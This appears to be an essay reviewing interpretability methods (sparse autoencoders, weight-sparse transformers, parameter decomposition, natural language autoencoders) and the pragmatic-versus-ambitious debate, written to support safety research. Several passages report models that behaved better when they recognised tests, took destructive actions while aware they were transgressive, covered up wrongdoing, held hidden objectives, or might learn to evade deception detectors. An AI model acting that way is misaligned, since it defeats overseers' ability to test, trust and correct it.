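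### Finding differences between two models

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did include the comparison step. They collected two models' answers to the same 1,000 user prompts and looked for systematic differences in two ways. In the first, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the team grouped and summarised them. In the second, they ran all the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for latents that fired more often on one model's text than on the other's.

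The SAE method and the language model were about equally accurate on new prompts. The language model's findings were more general, while the SAE method's were often about particular symbols. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. It also explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation, which the language model detected only indirectly. On a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

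Neither method found that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume its user was a woman. The assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers, and Kempf and colleagues used the SAE to analyze only those answers. An SAE on Gemma's own activations might have done better, but they didn't try one. They knew both methods had missed the assumption because they had chosen a model with a known quirk. When they compared two versions of a commercial model, they could check the differences they found but couldn't tell how many they had missed.

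Whether a task involves known or unknown concepts therefore explains only part of SAEs' results. SAEs beat competing methods at generating hypotheses about text, roughly tied with them at comparing models' answers, and lost to them in AuditBench, although all three tasks involve unknown concepts. A language model that can read and write prompts is a strong competitor at discovering unknown concepts, and Peng and colleagues' explanation of SAEs' earlier losses gives no reason to expect SAEs to beat it.

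### Anthropic's examinations of new models

Anthropic has nevertheless brought SAEs into its checks on new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first safety report to use mechanistic interpretability. In the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with SAE latents as practical tools, alongside activation oracles and attribution graphs.

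Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on the model's internals, covering destructive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that section, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic picked out the important latents using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each latent would affect the output. The summary lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

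This is close to the use that Peng and colleagues recommend. An investigator has a record of the model doing something odd, doesn't know why it did so, and wants ideas to test.

Interpreting the labels requires more caution. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware they were transgressive. That conclusion depends on the evidence for what the internal signals mean. Labels can be too broad, as with the supposed reasoning latents that fired on words like "wait", and a latent for "guilt" could be responding to the vocabulary of apology. Gradients can show that a latent affects what the model does next, but not whether its label is right.

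## Weight-sparse models and other routes: is the limit one of method?

SAEs and transcoders build a dictionary for a model that has already been trained. Other methods should avoid their faults if those faults come from this procedure, but not if they come from the models themselves. Researchers have tried at least three alternatives: training models with few connections, splitting a model's weights instead of its activations, and having a language model describe activations in words. Each avoids some of the faults of SAEs, but none has explained a whole language model.

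### Models with few connections

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, later tried changing the model instead of the dictionary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part of a network feeds another. In an ordinary, "dense" model, nearly all weights are nonzero, so every neuron reads from every entry, or channel, of the residual stream.

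After each training step, the team kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then reduced that share over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron that can use only a few channels has little opportunity to spread a concept over many. The team also allowed only about a quarter of the activation entries to be nonzero at each point. They left one part dense, a table of how often each token follows each other token. This table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

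To see whether this made the models easier to understand, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. The parts they could remove, called nodes, were single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The team froze each removed node at its average value over the training text and used an optimiser to find a small set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

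One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

- In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
- A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to look, and the second neuron's signal as the information to copy.
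- The head copies that information to the last token, where a positive value makes the model close the string with a double mark and a negative value with a single one.

To illustrate the attention step with made-up numbers, suppose the text has four tokens, and the opening mark has an attention score of 4 while the other three have 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the opening mark gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95%, of the attention. If the copied signal is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the last token receives about +0.95 or −0.95.

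This explains why the head attends to the quotation mark. Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku could not show why a head attends where it does. The circuit is sufficient for the task, since the model can still do it with everything else frozen. Deleting the circuit's few nodes severely harms performance.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

A second circuit gave a better test of understanding. The task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. An average is a poor way to count, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could predict when it would fail. In this simplified version, the cut-off is 0.075:

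| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two |
| Short flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two, wrongly |
| Long nested list | 2 | 60 | 0.03 | One, wrongly |

The team found both kinds of mistake in the full, unpruned model. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which is some evidence that sparse and dense models solve the task in similar ways. Sharkey and colleagues use "understanding" to mean predicting behaviour from mechanisms, so by their definition the result counts as understanding of one narrow behaviour.

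These circuits cover little of the models they come from. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The account of bracket counting leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 edges. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, is only partly explained. The team chose these three tasks because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

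*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimer, 2026) found that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description that identifies what the weight is used for. This is a stricter standard than variance explained, because it requires describing what each weight does. But the percentage doesn't show how much of the model's performance depends on the described weights.

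### Smaller circuits at a high price

For the same performance on a task, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary text equally well. Part of that gap probably arises because Gao, Rajaram and colleagues measured size by counting edges but removed only nodes. In a dense model, ten channels that feed ten neurons have 100 edges, even if few of them matter, while in a sparse model they might have 20. They say it would be better to remove edges directly.

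Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They consider it infeasible to use this method to explain the most capable models fully or to train interpretable replacements for them. They found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret. Training on more text also improved the model, but generally made its circuits larger.

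On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The team suggests that a little superposition may always be useful to a model, or that their models were too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with the millions of latents in a large SAE.

A sparse model has no separate dictionary and therefore no reconstruction error, but its circuits explain the sparse model, not the dense models people use. To connect the two, the team trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

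A bridge's encoder keeps only the largest values and its decoder is linear, so, as the team points out, the bridge can be seen as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Anyone who uses bridges to explain an existing model therefore still has to ask how much the translation loses. The advantage over an ordinary SAE is that training also requires the sparse model's computations to match the dense model's, though the evidence that they do is still preliminary.

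### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition splits an ordinary model's weights into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three conditions for these parts: they should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses the method to study a model's computations directly.

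In the version that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced, each weight matrix W is approximated by a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures the activation along one direction v and outputs a multiple of one direction u. For example, a matrix that turns (x, y) into (2x, 3y) splits into one piece that produces (2x, 0) and another that produces (0, 3y). On the input (5, 0), the second piece outputs zero, so removing it doesn't change the result. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method handle features in superposition. A remainder term accounts for any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

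Deciding which pieces an input needs is hard because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose that on some input one piece adds 10 to an output and another subtracts 10. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both seem unnecessary, but removing only one shifts the output by 10. Pairs of SAE latents caused the same problem when they cancelled outside the direction of greatest variance. Earlier versions of parameter decomposition tried random combinations of partial removals. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination that changes the output most, and train the pieces to keep the output the same even then.

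They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Compared with transcoders, they report a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction, pieces that were about as easy to interpret, and less splitting of one function across many narrow parts. The method also works on attention, where they found pieces that perform one function across several attention heads. To demonstrate the method, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

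If these results hold up, they answer two complaints about sparse dictionaries, that they split features and that they leave a gap around attention. The forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that searching for damaging removals mattered a great deal for identifying the parts that affect an output, and that this casts some doubt on circuits found in other ways. The same doubt could apply to OpenAI's sparse circuits, because the main test froze everything outside the circuit together at one set of values.

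The method does measure coverage, as the performance the model keeps when only a few pieces act on each input. This standard is demanding because it applies to the whole model and to the most damaging removals the search can find. But it doesn't show how much of that performance a person understands. The team that developed the method also ran the comparisons with transcoders, on a model far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

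The method also assumes, more basically, that a network has separable mechanisms at all. Bushnaq and colleagues reason that a network which used all its mechanisms equally on every input couldn't be split into functional parts. They assume typical networks aren't like that, and say in a footnote that one has to accept philosophically that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. If much of a large model's computation isn't modular, this method should fail on that part too.

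### Describing activations in words

SAEs and attribution graphs produce complicated objects that trained researchers still have to interpret, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the SAE's dictionary of features with ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

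The team first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation accurately. The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. To keep the text readable, the team relied on the initial training and penalized the verbalizer for drifting away from it.

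After training on the summaries alone, the descriptions accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, rising to 60 to 80% (an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4) by the end of training. Many SAEs reach similar values, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scaled every activation to the same length and studied different models, so we can't tell from these figures which method captures more. Still, a few paragraphs of text can account for most of the variance without a list of latents fixed in advance.

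This extra variance made the descriptions more accurate only in some ways. They got better at revealing facts that the team knew an activation should contain, though some gains were small. On one classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. But the verbalizer's rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, it named a source that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true.

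To check whether the two models had developed a private code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. A harder problem is that the verbalizer is itself a language model that nobody can fully explain. It doesn't show which part of an activation led to which sentence, and it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

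The method has nonetheless been useful in safety work, mostly as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was not English. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In tests on the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's auditing game, AI agents that used these descriptions found the cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing its training data.

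Natural language autoencoders could therefore avoid the fixed dictionary and the separate labelling step that make SAEs hard to use. But like SAEs, they describe activations rather than computations. Variance explained is also an especially weak measure for them, because some of the text that helps reconstruct the activation is false.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority in March 2025. That became part of a wider programme in December, when Neel Nanda and his colleagues said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, find a "proxy task" that measures progress on it with today's models, and start with simple methods such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. They develop something more complicated only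 if those fail.

Their case rests partly on disappointment with the results of ambitious work, including their own. They also think researchers can easily fool themselves without an outside test. In 2024 they worked to reduce SAEs' reconstruction error without knowing how low it needed to be or what a given reduction would make possible. They say they learned much more from experiments such as the one on harmful requests.

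Their main example is Anthropic's examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts worked, and that pursuing near-complete understanding had not helped. SAEs did no better than this simple method. The direction might itself have contained something that encouraged misbehaviour, although Nanda and his colleagues think this unlikely.

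The argument is weakest in moving from the proxy to the real goal. Nanda and his colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. They recommend looking for such failures and replacing tasks that no longer measure progress towards the goal. This depends on researchers noticing the failures in time, and a problem that appears only in future models may not show up in today's tests.

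Nanda also thinks the most ambitious version of the project, full understanding, is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. He expects competition to push companies to deploy AI systems at or above human level before anyone can overcome the technical and practical barriers. His doubt is partly about time, and he and his colleagues concede that more ambitious goals might be reachable with enough time and investment.

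They also think networks contain some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that matter for performance. On this view, interpretability has succeeded mainly on the clear part. They point out that larger SAEs keep finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, which suggests that the error isn't just interference. If they are right about the tail, better methods would still leave a great deal to explain.

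### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao defends the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's team. He gives two main reasons for wanting to understand a model completely. First, knowing a model's mechanisms can distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well, such as that it is aligned or that it is only pretending to be. He compares this to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program one at a time. Second, future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

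Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress by replacing a model's activations with what an explanation predicts and checking whether performance drops. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve. But a test on which every method scores zero can't show that the field is getting closer to full understanding, and someone who thinks full understanding is impossible would expect the same result.

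Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. In a well-known 2022 study, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a model picks the right name in a sentence. Each head had 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, even without the feed-forward layers, which the study left out. Sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be interpretable while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. He expects it will be possible to extend the technique to existing models.

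Sparse models are too inefficient to become large, so Gao's plan depends on what researchers can learn from small ones. He hopes they could first build a fully interpretable model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-1, then use what they learn to build the equivalent of GPT-2. This requires small sparse models and large dense ones to share recurring mechanisms. The bracket mistake that carried over to dense models is encouraging, but it shows only one shared shortcut in a simple coding task, not shared mechanisms behind the abilities that make large models worrying.

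### Whether a person could hold the explanation

A commenter on Gao's post asks what full understanding of a model would mean. If one person must be able to answer any question about the model, the commenter thinks full understanding is unattainable, because a model absorbs too much detail about the world to fit in a human mind. A weaker goal would allow the person enough time to look things up for each question. But to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to know that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model contradicts it. If approximate answers are good enough, the commenter doesn't see why the programme should be called ambitious.

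AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes a similar argument based on model size. A terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp. People can't fully explain how they make their own decisions, and the idea that a model reasons in steps a person could follow is only an assumption.

This problem is serious even for a modest model. Ten million nonzero weights is within the range of OpenAI's sparse models. At ten words per weight, describing every weight in a model that size would take 100 million words, the length of a thousand long books, and would still leave out how the weights work together.

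But an explanation doesn't have to fit in one person's head to be useful. No engineer knows every part of an airliner, yet engineers can still find out why one failed, because each part has a known job and a limited set of connections. The objection therefore depends on models lacking that kind of organisation. The objection's point about hidden structure is harder to answer. Parameter decomposition tries to address it by searching for parts that seem irrelevant but whose removal damages the model, though it can only check the inputs that researchers try. Another reader of Gao's post wonders whether each small region of the data might have its own valid explanation, with no single explanation covering them all.

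Language models could do much of the reading, as Gao's team and some of his supporters hope. That would make the amount of detail manageable, but people would have to trust one model's account of another, as they already do with natural language autoencoders.

### What task scores leave out

Another argument for ambitious work is that developers who train a model until a deception detector stops reacting may teach the model to hide deception from the detector. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become. The commenter suggests that a deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause of the deception, and might also be harder for a model to evade. The claim about evasion is the least certain, because no one has yet produced such an explanation for a large model.

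A 2026 criticism of the pragmatic programme is that research will survive or die out according to its task scores. Methods that look inside a model take more effort than prompting but have to compete with it on the same task. A method that reveals how a model represents something looks like a failure if it doesn't beat the baseline. Researchers may then keep the tools that raise scores, whether or not these help anyone learn how the model works. The critic's example is natural language autoencoders, which help in audits but can't show that the reasoning they describe took place.

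This objection is weaker because proxy tasks can measure more than practical usefulness. Nanda and his colleagues also count testing a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis as a proxy task. The bracket experiment was an excellent example, since the team used the circuit to predict which lists would fool the model and then showed that they did. Ambitious research can also optimize for a score, as the work on reconstruction error showed.

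The two programmes are therefore closer on testing than their titles suggest. They differ mainly in how long they would support work that can't yet pass a useful test. Nanda and his colleagues recommend stopping to check after about two weeks, but they allow more time for naturally slower research and want some of the field to continue basic science. Gao's plan could take years to reach a model as capable as GPT-2. Whether that is too slow depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive, which interpretability research can't settle.
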